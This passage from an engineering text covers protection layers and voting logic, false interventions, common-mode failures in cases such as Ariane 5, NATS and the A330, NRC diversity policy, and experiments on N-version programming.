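| 1 of 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 199 |
| 2 of 2 | 199 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.04 | 6 |

The last row shows one reason to have four divisions, as many nuclear plants do. If technicians take one channel out of service, two-of-four becomes two-of-three. A two-of-three system that loses a channel becomes two-of-two if the logic counts the missing channel as silent, or one-of-two if the logic counts it as calling for action.

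The redesigned MCAS resembles two-out-of-two voting, since it does nothing if its sensors disagree. That is reasonable for a handling aid that pilots can fly without, but it would be a poor choice for a reactor trip.

The table understates the problem of false actions, because quiet occasions are far more common than real demands. If one occasion in 10,000 is a real demand, one-of-two voting acts falsely about 199 times for every real demand, and two-of-three voting about three times. Even with two-of-three voting, an operator who assumes that the latest intervention is false will usually be right.

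Under the same assumption, one-of-two misses about two fewer demands per 10,000 than two-of-three, or one fewer in roughly 50 million occasions. It also adds about a million false actions over that period, so as a rough test, it is worth having only if a missed demand is at least about a million times as bad as a false action. That may be true of a plant that can restart cheaply after a false trip but would poison a town if it exploded. It is unlikely to be true of an aircraft, where a false action can itself kill.

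A low rate of false actions per decision can still produce frequent false actions if the monitor makes many decisions. If a car's monitor makes 9,000 decisions an hour and wrongly intervenes in three of every 10,000, it will brake unnecessarily almost three times an hour on average, assuming its errors are independent. Designers should therefore state the false-action target per hour or per year of operation.

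Another way to reduce false actions is to wait for a reading to persist. A two-second wait would have kept the Qantas spikes from triggering the override at cruising height, as the rule below 500 feet would have done near the ground. It would not have helped on the 737 MAX, where the faulty sensor read high for the whole flight. There may also be no time to wait in a real emergency, since a car at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds.

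### What frequent false interventions lead to

A spurious trip in a chemical plant stops production and also adds risk, because the operators then have to restart the process. Startup takes the plant through temperatures and flows that are rare in normal running, often with some protections bypassed. A sudden stop can also upset other units that depend on the one that tripped. An analyst should include the demands that spurious trips create in the layer-of-protection analysis.

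False interventions can also lead people to distrust, and stop using, equipment that still works. During the Qantas flight, stall and overspeed warnings kept sounding although the aircraft was near neither condition. The second autopilot was using good data and would have reduced the captain's workload, but he flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The ATSB found this understandable given the crew's falling trust in the aircraft's systems. Manual flying also let him respond faster if the nose dropped again.

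The next step is often to weaken the protection. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. The engineers had therefore programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the human supervisor took over. The car maker's automatic emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both choices reduced false braking, but the supervisor had been looking at her phone, and nothing else was left that would brake in time.

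Uber's concern was reasonable, because hard braking is not always safe. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² for an obstacle that does not exist. A driver 20 m behind at the same speed takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car still hits the first, with a speed difference of 7.5 m/s (27 km/h). On an empty road, the same unnecessary braking would delay the car by a few seconds.

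Fenn and colleagues point out that designers who use a monitor to simply disconnect a complex function are assuming that losing the function is less serious than having it go wrong. For an aircraft's flight controls, both can be fatal, so the harness needs a backup controller that can keep the aircraft flying. A false override is only as safe as that controller. If the backup can keep the aircraft level but cannot land it, an hour of unnecessary overrides may use up the fuel needed to reach an airport.

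### What the remedies give up

Independent sensors are a remedy for a false reading, but they add maintenance, and healthy sensors can disagree. On the A330, the left and right sensors read differently in a sideslip, so Airbus did not use a simple vote, and the method it chose instead had the 1.2-second gap. A tight limit on disagreement disables the protection too often, and a loose one lets some false readings through.

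Limiting an override's authority protects against errors that nobody foresaw. Designers can cap the size of an action, its speed, how often it repeats and the conditions in which it is available. The cap has to cover the total effect. MCAS limited each burst but not the sum, and the A330's two functions each had a limit, but the software added their effects. But a capped action may not be enough in a severe emergency, and an override that a pilot can overpower gives less protection from a confused pilot. Some actions can't sensibly be capped, since a half-closed feed valve may not stop a runaway reaction.

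A clear indication lets people see which layer has acted and on what evidence. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but the software activated it only in aircraft with an optional gauge. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. A US House report, described by Business Jet Traveler, found that the alert did not work on about 80 percent of the fleet. The Qantas crew, by contrast, had too many messages. They kept scrolling past, and the instruction to switch off the faulty air data unit did not appear in time. Each extra message makes the others harder to notice, so designers have to choose which ones a crew can do without.

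Crews also need time to understand indications. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The House report found that one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an uncommanded MCAS activation in a simulator. Designers who rely on people to correct a false override should measure how long ordinary crews take to do so when they are not expecting the fault and other alarms are sounding.

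### Overriding the overrider

The last remedy is a way to switch the override off. The first Lion Air crew saved their aircraft this way, but the 737 MAX's cut-out switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS, leaving only the hand wheel. The switches therefore worked well only if the crew used them early, and neither the flight manual nor the training had mentioned MCAS. A good disengagement control removes only the faulty action and still works after that action has been going on for a while.

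Any way to cancel an override also creates a new way to miss a demand. If a two-of-three system misses about 0.0003 of demands and people wrongly cancel one genuine action in a hundred, the total missed rises to about 0.0103, more than thirty times as high. Better sensors would then hardly change the result. People wrongly cancelled a genuine action at Three Mile Island, where the emergency pumps started correctly and the operators then throttled them.

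The right balance depends on which error does more harm and how quickly. If a false action is only expensive, as with most reactor trips, operators should be able to reset the layer only after it has finished acting and they have checked the cause. If a false action can kill within seconds, the pilot or driver needs a control that works at once. That control should require a distinct movement that is hard to make by accident, and a display in the cockpit or control room should show when the protection is off.

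A decision engine should not have that control, just as it should not be able to request a bypass. An uncrewed vehicle may have nobody else to use the control in time, so its designers have to make false overrides survivable. One option is a graded response, in which the car slows gently if one of three channels reports an obstacle and brakes hard only when a second channel reports it too. A single faulty channel then causes a mild slowdown instead of an emergency stop. However, the car loses some braking distance whenever the first channel is right and the second is late, so the monitor has to start responding further from the obstacle.

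## Finding what the layers share

The miss rates calculated for two-of-three voting hold only if the channels fail independently, and copies of the same program usually do not.

### Why copying a program does not help

Because a program is a fixed rule for turning inputs into outputs, two copies with the same input and stored data give the same answer, right or wrong. A programming fault can have no effect for millions of inputs, then affect every copy on the first input that triggers it.

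Suppose a program mishandles one input in 10,000. If three copies failed independently, all three would fail together about once in a trillion inputs. Identical copies given identical inputs fail together once in 10,000 inputs, which is no better than having one copy.

Real channels rarely receive the same input, since each may have its own sensor. Ashmore and colleagues call the deliberate use of such differences *data diversity*. It helps when a fault affects only a narrow range of inputs. If the chemical reactor's trip program fails only on a reading of exactly 100.00 °C, three thermometers with slightly different readings will probably keep two of the channels working. But if it fails whenever the temperature rises by more than 5 °C in a second, all three thermometers will record the rise and all three channels will fail.

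The trigger may also be a physical event that affects every copy at once. Ashmore and colleagues describe a front-line military aircraft whose computers all failed and restarted as it passed the speed of sound. The aircraft had been thoroughly tested, and dozens were in service. Momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying, and the pilot did not notice. Engineers discovered the failure only because a weapons test required them to record extra data.

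Many systems keep a standby copy that takes over when the active one stops. This works well if the active copy stopped because a circuit broke, but if an input stopped it, the standby may process the same input and stop too.

### When the standby fails too

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket had two units for measuring its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. About 37 seconds into the flight, both tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold a number above 32,767, and the value was too large. The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly.

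The program treated the error as a hardware failure and shut down its processor, as the specification required. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit followed within a 72-millisecond cycle. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern, which the flight computer processed as flight data, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from the airflow, and the boosters tore loose. Their separation correctly triggered the self-destruct system, which relied on the physical links between the stages and did not need the failed units.

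The calculation that failed had no use after lift-off. It aligned the units on the ground, but a requirement more than ten years old kept it running for 50 seconds so that earlier Arianes could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Launch teams had used the feature once, in 1989. The developers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, after reasoning that those values could not grow too large.

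The tests, like the software, did not account for Ariane 5's trajectory. The project partners had agreed to leave it out of the units' specification, so the supplier never tested a unit against it. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the real units. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

British air traffic control has failed twice in similar ways. Walmsley, Anderson and colleagues investigated the first failure for NATS, the company that controls most UK airspace, and its regulator (*NATS System Failure 12 December 2014*, 2015). A primary server sent flight data to the controllers' workstations, and a secondary server was ready to take over. The software should have allowed up to 193 controller and supervisor roles, but one check used a limit of 151. The error dated from the 1990s and did no harm until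 NATS added military roles that brought the number in use to 153.

The next day someone accidentally put a workstation into a viewing mode left over from training, which controllers did not need. The server then built a table of all 153 roles, the check failed, and the primary server shut down. The secondary server processed the same commands from the workstation and shut down too. Controllers switched to manual methods and kept aircraft safely apart. A separate flight-data system kept running, and engineers used it to reload the servers in about an hour, but the failure affected up to 1,900 flights.

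The second case, on 28 August 2023, involved a different system with better physical separation. The program that converts incoming flight plans for the UK system ran on two machines with separate power supplies and data feeds. The program received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and looked for the points where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. The exit point was missing from the airline's original plan, so the program tried the points that followed it. It found a match for DVL, the code for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

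The program now had a flight plan in which the aircraft left the UK before entering it. It stopped to avoid passing wrong data to controllers. The backup took over, read the same plan and stopped too. NATS says the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds. Its investigators found that the company's requirements had included logic for such a case, but the manufacturer had inadvertently left it out of the code.

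Restarting the program did not help, because an upstream message system kept delivering the same plan. The engineers could not tell which plan was responsible, and almost four and a half hours passed before the supplier showed them how to isolate it. Meanwhile, controllers relied on four hours of stored flight data and plans staff typed in by hand. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the CAA, the UK's aviation regulator, reports that manual entry could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800. There were no safety incidents, but the disruption affected more than 700,000 people.

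The program had processed more than 15 million plans in almost five years without both machines failing. If plans behaved like independent trials, that record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates higher than one double failure in five million plans. At about three million plans a year, that rate would mean a double failure every twenty months on average.

A standby should therefore not automatically accept the input that stopped the active copy. It can set that input aside for a person to examine and carry on with the rest. NATS agrees that removing the one plan would have been better, but its program could not identify which plan to remove. A safety harness cannot always skip an input, however, because the reading that crashed the trip may mark the start of a runaway. In that case the standby should shut the feed valve.

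### Three computers at touchdown

Slightly different inputs can also make every copy fail. The Airbus A330 has three primary flight control computers. Each has a command channel and a monitoring channel that calculate the same rudder order separately, and the computer drops out if their results differ too much. On 14 June 2020, a China Airlines A330 lost all three computers while landing on a wet runway at Taipei.

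AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. At touchdown, the computers switched to a different rule for controlling the aircraft on the ground while the pilot was moving the rudder pedals. The two channels in each computer were running well out of step. *A real-world Byzantine failure* (Daniels, 2021) explains that the channels therefore read different input values and disagreed. The first computer dropped out, and control passed to the second and then the third, which also dropped out because their channels were out of step too. A workshop later found nothing wrong with the first computer.

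The aircraft had several ways of slowing down, and most of them depended on these computers. The ground spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, needed at least one working computer. The automatic brakes needed two, and the thrust reversers needed an unlocking signal from the first or the third. The aircraft lost all three systems at once. The pilots could still steer, in a simpler control mode, and brake with the pedals. They stopped 30 feet before the end of the runway. Airbus found no earlier case in 8.7 million flights by similarly equipped aircraft.

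In the rocket, both air traffic systems and the A330, a built-in check worked as programmed and switched off healthy hardware. The Ariane board attributed the shutdown on the rocket to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures, for which switching to a standby makes sense. It recommended treating software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* adds that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. That advice needs a condition, because the Qantas A330 pitched down in response to false values that carried no warning. A unit that has detected an error in itself should keep sending data only if it marks the data as suspect and the receiving computer is programmed to handle the mark.

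### A checklist of shared causes

To find shared causes, a reviewer can trace each protection layer back from the valve through the logic to the sensor, then to the tools and people that produced and maintain it. The reviewer should question anything that two layers share.

| What layers may share | How it can defeat them together | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Every team builds in the same wrong limit | Who worked out the limit, and from what data? |
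| Sensors | One false reading misleads the engine, the alarm and the trip | Does any layer measure a different quantity? |
| Code | All copies mishandle the same input | What does the standby do with an input that stopped the active copy? |
| Libraries | Different programs call the same faulty routine | Which operating system and purchased components does each layer contain? |
| Hardware | One design defect affects every unit | Do the layers use the same processor or input card? |
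| Power | A surge or a low voltage upsets all the electronics | What happens if the voltage is wrong but not zero? |
| Clocks | Counters overflow together, or channels drift out of step | What happens if the time jumps, stops or reaches its maximum? |
| Networks | One failed switch cuts off or floods every layer | Can each layer act with the network down? |
| Build tools | A compiler puts the same error into different programs | Do testers check the finished program or only its source? |
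| Updates | One bad file reaches every channel | Can a single release change two layers? |
| Maintenance | A technician repeats a mistake on each channel | Who works on which channel, and when? |
| People | One wrong belief leads to wrong actions on several layers | Who is in a position to disagree? |

Not every shared item is dangerous. If the chemical reactor's trip loses power, springs move its valves to their safe positions, so a complete power failure cannot defeat it. But a drop in voltage might defeat it by garbling the temperature reading while leaving enough current to hold the feed valve open. The reviewer has to consider the worst way the shared item could fail, which is often not a complete loss.

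Clocks are easy to overlook when checking what layers share. In 2015 the FAA warned that all the generator control units on a Boeing 787 could shut down together after 248 days of continuous power. A counter in their software overflowed at that point, so units that had started at the same time would shut down at the same time. Restarting them on different days would have prevented this without any new software.

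Maintenance can undo redundancy that the designers got right. In 1983, mechanics left small oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines TriStar. All three engines lost their oil over the sea near Miami, and the crew landed only because they restarted the engine they had shut down first. The obvious remedy is to have different people work on redundant channels, or to do the work on different days with a test in between.

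Shared libraries and tools are hard to find, because two teams may each buy a component without knowing that the other uses it. Ashmore and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers injected faults into the start-up stage of otherwise quite different programs and produced common failures. They also note that the aviation software standard DO-178C treats every step completed before two versions diverge as a possible source of common errors. Those steps include writing the requirements if both teams start from one document.

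Attackers can also get in through networks and updates. In 2017, malware reached the safety controllers of an industrial plant, so a reviewer should not assume that only the control system is exposed.

### One update for every machine

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security product, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The sensor runs partly in the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. An organisation with two servers in separate buildings could lose both, because both received the same update.

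CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how the file got through. The company regularly sends its sensors new rules for recognising attacks. For one type of rule, the definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's program supplied only 20. The rules used in testing, and the first ones released, accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The July update included a rule that required a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash.

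A separate checking program had examined the new rules, but it too expected 21 inputs. The company had also tested the new type of rule in various Windows environments, again with a rule that matched any value. Several checks had missed the same error because they shared an assumption. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* says Linux and macOS machines were unaffected because they do not use that file.

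The company puts each new version of the sensor through Microsoft's certification tests, which use the rule files that exist at the time. It classed later rule files as configuration data, not code. This distinction is unsafe for a harness because a wrong number for a trip set point can disable the trip, just as a programming error can.

CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of inputs and now releases rules in stages, first to a small group of machines and then to larger groups. Engineers can update redundant safety channels the same way, watching one for a while before updating the next. Staging would have exposed the CrowdStrike crash almost at once, but not the wrong limit of 151 in the air traffic software, which had been there for years without causing a failure. When an update repairs a dangerous fault, staging also leaves that fault in the channels still waiting for the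 update.

A decision engine may need a new version every week, while its harness may go years without a change. The two should have separate release systems, with different people authorised to use them. If one account can update both, a single mistake or stolen password can defeat both.

### Assuming the shared fault exists

A checklist finds only the shared causes that someone thinks to look for. The US nuclear regulator therefore asks applicants to assume that a shared software fault exists, and to show what would happen. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the same guidance that describes the four echelons of defence, tells reviewers how to judge the result. The underlying method, which the NRC published in 1994, runs roughly as follows:

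1. Divide the control and protection systems into blocks. A fault inside one block should have no credible way of spreading to another, except through the wrong signals it may send.
2. Group the blocks that could contain the same fault. Blocks with the same software belong together.
3. Assume that a fault disables every block in one group at the same moment.
4. Take each accident and upset in the plant's safety analysis, and work out how the plant responds with that group disabled.
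5. Show that something different still protects the plant, or that the consequences are acceptable. If neither is true, change the design.
6. Repeat this for every other group.

The method does not require a probability for the shared fault. According to the NRC, traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely such a failure is, but engineers can still work out its effects. They must also consider a fault that makes equipment act when it should not, in which case the false action itself starts the accident.

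Suppose the chemical reactor's owners bought one model of programmable controller for the alarm, all three trip channels and the equipment that carries out the decision engine's valve commands. All of these go into one group. The resulting assessment, shown below, uses invented events.

| Event, with every controller of that model disabled | What is left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cooling pump stops | Relief valve | Passes if the valve is large enough for a runaway |
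| The controllers open the feed fully and shut off the water | Relief valve | Passes only if the valve can also cope with full feed |
| The mixture overheats and a seal leaks toxic vapour at low pressure | Operator with a separate gauge and a hand valve | Passes only if there is time to act |

The relief valve does not protect against the third event, in which the pressure never gets high enough to open it. The owners could add a simple temperature switch that cuts power to the feed valve without using any of the controllers. It is important to analyze every accident because a backup that is different enough from the other layers may still fail to protect against some of them.

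The result also depends on the grouping. If the analysts put the alarm and the trip in separate groups because they come from different makers, but both contain the same communications software, the assessment will count one as a backup for the other. The checklist is most useful for choosing the groups.

The NRC considers these common-mode failures less likely than the accidents a plant must ordinarily withstand, so it lets analysts use realistic starting conditions instead of the worst ones and apply less strict limits on the consequences. Analysts also don't have to assume that a second, unrelated accident happens at the same time.

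The effort also depends on the consequences of failure. A reactor trip system always needs the detailed assessment, while the failure of a chiller that cools the control room matters less, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut the plant down. Connections can raise a system's category: if a trip signal can reach its final device only through control equipment, everything on that path belongs in the highest category. A chemical plant that routed its trip through the decision engine's computer would have to assess the engine as part of the protection system.

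An applicant can exclude some faults from the assessment by showing that there is enough diversity within the system, or by completely testing a very simple device. The NRC considers most digital systems too complex to test completely.

### How the policy changed

Regulators worried about common-mode failures before protection systems were digital. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor makers to examine their designs for them. The commission's 1971 design criteria listed "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters that still needed specific requirements. In 1979 NRC staff applied the idea to computers when they reviewed a protection system that Westinghouse had proposed. They divided the system into blocks and asked what would happen if similar blocks failed together.

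The Commission made such assessments general policy for new reactor designs in 1993. Applicants had to analyse each assumed common-mode failure for each event in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, they had to provide a different means of performing either that function or another function that would protect the plant. This backup did not have to meet the standards for safety equipment, but it had to be good enough for the job. Applicants also had to give operators displays and manual controls that the same failure was unlikely to disable.

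In May 2023, the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* gave applicants more options. They may use a risk analysis to show that a common failure contributes too little risk to matter, or rely on design measures other than diversity, with stronger justification for greater risks. If a failure is significant and applicants do not show that those measures are adequate, they must still provide a different means of protection. The independent displays and controls are also still required, although applicants can propose another approach that is equally safe.

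The staff's draft policy said that an assessment "may" demonstrate that a failure is preventable, manageable or insignificant. The Commission changed "may" to "must". The May 2024 guidance turned the new policy into steps for reviewers. A year later, the president ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale by November 2026, so an applicant should confirm which version is in force before relying on the details.

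### Is compulsory diversity out of date?

The US nuclear industry had pressed for the change. Its trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, proposed allowing rigorous design and hazard analysis to replace a diverse backup. Supporters point out that the 1993 rule was written when regulators had little experience of digital protection. Engineers now have better development standards, and other industries have used certified safety controllers for decades. A second system also costs money, needs its own maintenance and can act when it shouldn't. If a plant keeps ageing analogue equipment with scarce spare parts to avoid that expense, the rule may make the plant less safe.

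The NRC accepted part of this. Its 2024 guidance recognises that no single solution suits every digital system, and lists features that contribute to defence in depth, such as separating a system into segments and running its programs on a fixed timetable. But the NRC did not accept good development alone as sufficient. The guidance states that faults can survive traditional development, checking and testing, and that engineers cannot know all the ways a complex system may fail. The applicant therefore carries the burden of proof.

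The software failures described above partly support each side. A check on the size of a number would have saved Ariane 5, and setting one flight plan aside would have kept the 2023 system running. Neither fix needed a second program. However, these fixes are obvious only in hindsight, and each deals with one kind of fault. The A330's brake pedals and the controllers' manual methods worked even though nobody had predicted the particular fault. Good service records did not reveal the faults in advance.

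The risk-based route is also difficult because an applicant needs some estimate of how likely a common failure is to show that it is insignificant, and the same guidance says that traditional design analysis cannot supply one. The route is easiest to defend when the failure would do little harm even if it were certain to happen, as with the chiller. Where the failure of every channel could kill many people, the case depends entirely on that failure being unlikely, and a diverse means of protection is the safer choice.

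### Flaws that redundancy cannot repair

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that many accidents happen without any component failing, because the requirements are wrong or because parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody intended. Adding redundant copies does not prevent these accidents, since every copy also works as specified. Separate teams may even write quite different programs that cause the same accident if they start from the same flawed requirement.

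In Warsaw in 1993, for example, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in a crosswind, with one main wheel touching first. The software required evidence that the aircraft was on the ground, such as weight on both main legs or fast-spinning wheels, to prevent the spoilers and thrust reversers from operating in the air. The computers agreed with one another and followed their specification, but they did not receive that evidence for about nine seconds because one leg carried little weight and the wheels were sliding on water. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

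The cooled chemical reactor has a similar problem. If the stirrer stops, the fresh feed no longer mixes properly, so the reaction slows, the temperature falls, and neither the trip nor the relief valve activates. Unreacted material builds up. When an operator restarts the stirrer, it all reacts at once, much faster than the designers assumed when they chose the trip's set point and the size of the relief valve. The trip and the valve differ in almost every way, but both depend on the feed reacting as it arrives. An interlock that shuts off the feed whenever the stirrer stops would prevent the accident.

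Analysts using Leveson's method look for such traps by asking whether each control action could lead to harm if it is missing, happens when it should not, comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or goes on too long. They can then see that "start the stirrer" is dangerous when the vessel contains unreacted feed, without assuming that any part is broken. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, has built the method into its guidance for digital systems, which strengthens the industry's argument that money for a second system might sometimes be better spent analyzing the first.

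It is harder to say how often requirements are to blame. Ariane 5 fits Leveson's account well, since the supplier followed a specification that omitted the new trajectory. CrowdStrike's crash happened because two parts were built for different numbers of inputs. In both British air traffic failures, though, the intended behaviour was sound but the code did not implement it. Diverse programs might have helped in those two failures, but they would not have helped with the landing in Warsaw.

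The objection is also weaker against layers that work on different principles. A relief valve that responds to pressure can make up for a temperature limit set too high if its designers sized it from separate data, but it cannot make up for an error in data that both designs used. Designers should therefore run the nuclear assessment a second time with a different step 3, in which they assume that every block works perfectly but one shared belief about the process is false, instead of disabling a group of blocks.

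## Using diverse software and measuring what it gains

Three copies of a program fail together because they contain the same faults, so engineers have long tried writing three different programs instead. This might protect against ordinary coding errors, though it cannot correct a false belief that all the programmers share. Several experiments have measured how much protection it gives.

### Several programs and a vote

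In *N-version programming*, separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The N versions run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter outputs the majority answer.

When two versions disagree, there is no majority, so the designers must decide how the system should respond. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their results stayed too far apart. Swedish railways ran two programs around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed. For a trip, the simplest rule lets either version shut the feed valve.

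Two correct programs can also disagree. Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) gives the example of a railway controller that may stop either of two trains to let the other pass, provided all versions choose the same one. Designers handle this by making the versions compare intermediate results, but the programs must then calculate the same things in the same order, which makes them more alike. A reactor trip mostly avoids the problem because, right at the limit, it is acceptable either to trip or to wait a moment for the next reading.

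N-version programming is attractive because two versions that fail independently, each missing one demand in a thousand, would both miss only one in a million. Some supporters concluded that each version would need less testing, and one suggested buying the programs by mail order from hobbyists. These hopes depended on the assumption that versions fail independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

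### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, to write the same program, based on a problem from an aerospace company. The program takes up to 100 radar echoes and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 true-or-false results. The researchers had already corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment exposed.

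Each student wrote a program alone in Pascal, with 15 worked examples. A program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and each program got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million tests. A version failed a test if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

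Six versions never failed, and only four failed more than once in a thousand tests. The versions averaged 702 failures in a million tests, and the worst had 9,656. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times if they had failed independently. This actually happened 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On each of two inputs, eight versions failed.

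The researchers found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. Using students from two universities did not help, since all the shared faults the researchers first examined involved programs from both.

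Programs can also fail together because of different mistakes. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found versions with apparently unrelated errors that failed on the same inputs. Some inputs are special cases that are hard to handle correctly in several parts of the solution. Even if a reviewer compares two programs line by line and finds no common error, the programs may therefore not fail independently.

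Voting still helped a great deal. Averaged over all 2,925 possible trios, the published counts give about 37 failures per million, a nineteenth of the average for a single version. If versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

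### The dispute over the result

The result angered some supporters of the method. The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent it, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis argued that the experiment had measured a "casual programming process" instead of N-version programming as UCLA practised it. UCLA's six-language experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the question was whether versions failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ. The UCLA team had not published failure rates, so nobody could tell whether its versions failed independently. In an earlier UCLA experiment that did report rates, the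 average version failed 27 percent of its tests, although those tests may have been unusually hard.

The critics also called 200 acceptance tests inadequate, but the students had already done their own testing by then. In another experiment, Shimeall and Leveson found that even extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused joint failures. Programmers who overlook a case may well overlook it again when they write the tests.

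Another complaint was that the missile specification filled only six pages, while UCLA's filled 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was longer because it told programmers which algorithms and data structures to use, leaving less room for real differences between their programs.

Joseph objected that the experiment should not have counted cases in which the wrong versions disagreed with each other, because a voter gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make *similar* errors. Knight and Leveson said that a system which gives no answer has also failed. That is right for an aircraft, which needs a command, but less so for a machine that can stop safely whenever its versions disagree. The objection hardly applies to a trip decision, though, because there are only two possible answers, so any two versions that are both wrong agree with each other.

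The strongest reply to the critics was a replication by a NASA group that included Kelly. The group tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Bishop gives a better reason not to generalise from the size of the effect. The missile program combines many conditions with "or". If one condition is true, the result is true even if the program has made errors in the others. Internal errors therefore affect the result only when all the other conditions are false, and this happens on the same inputs for every version. Bishop estimates that this *error masking* alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be if the versions failed independently, which makes the missile problem something of a worst case. But a trip that acts on high temperature or high pressure or loss of cooling has the same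 structure, so its designers cannot dismiss the result as peculiar to missiles.

Later experiments used stricter development methods. In one on flight control, 11 of 12 versions had no known faults after the final acceptance tests. Bishop concludes from such results, slightly paradoxically, that diversity deserves the most confidence when each version is probably already free of faults. N-version programming is therefore weakest when a team uses it to make up for poor quality.

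Knight and Leveson concluded only that the independence assumption had failed for this program. They said that anyone who had relied on that assumption should wait for more evidence before using the method in critical systems, but they did not call the method useless.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had predicted the result a year earlier in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagine all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. The fraction of those programs that would fail on an input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult that input is.

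Now pick two of the programs at random. On a particular input x their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But a protection system doesn't face the same input every time. Averaging over the inputs it meets in service gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second step uses the definition of variance. Someone who assumes independence keeps only the first term and omits the variance. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which hardly ever happens, so randomly chosen versions fail together more often than the product of their average failure probabilities suggests. This happens even if the teams never communicated or copied anything.

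Suppose each version fails with probability 0.1 on 1 percent of inputs and never fails on the rest. Its average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand. Multiplying their averages gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of a hundred. The difference, 0.000099, is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If one version fails, the input must be one of the difficult ones, so the chance that the second version also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

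Adding versions reduces failures, but slowly. In the example, a majority vote fails on 280 inputs per million with three versions and 86 per million with five. If the versions failed independently, a five-version vote would fail on about one input in a hundred million. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, a designer who assumes independence would expect five versions to keep the failure probability below one in a billion, but meeting that target takes seventeen.

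Voting makes failure more likely on inputs that most programs would get wrong. If 60 percent of programs would get an input wrong, a majority of three gets it wrong about 65 percent of the time, and adding more versions pushes that figure towards 100 percent. The share of such inputs therefore limits how reliable the system can become, however many versions the designers add.

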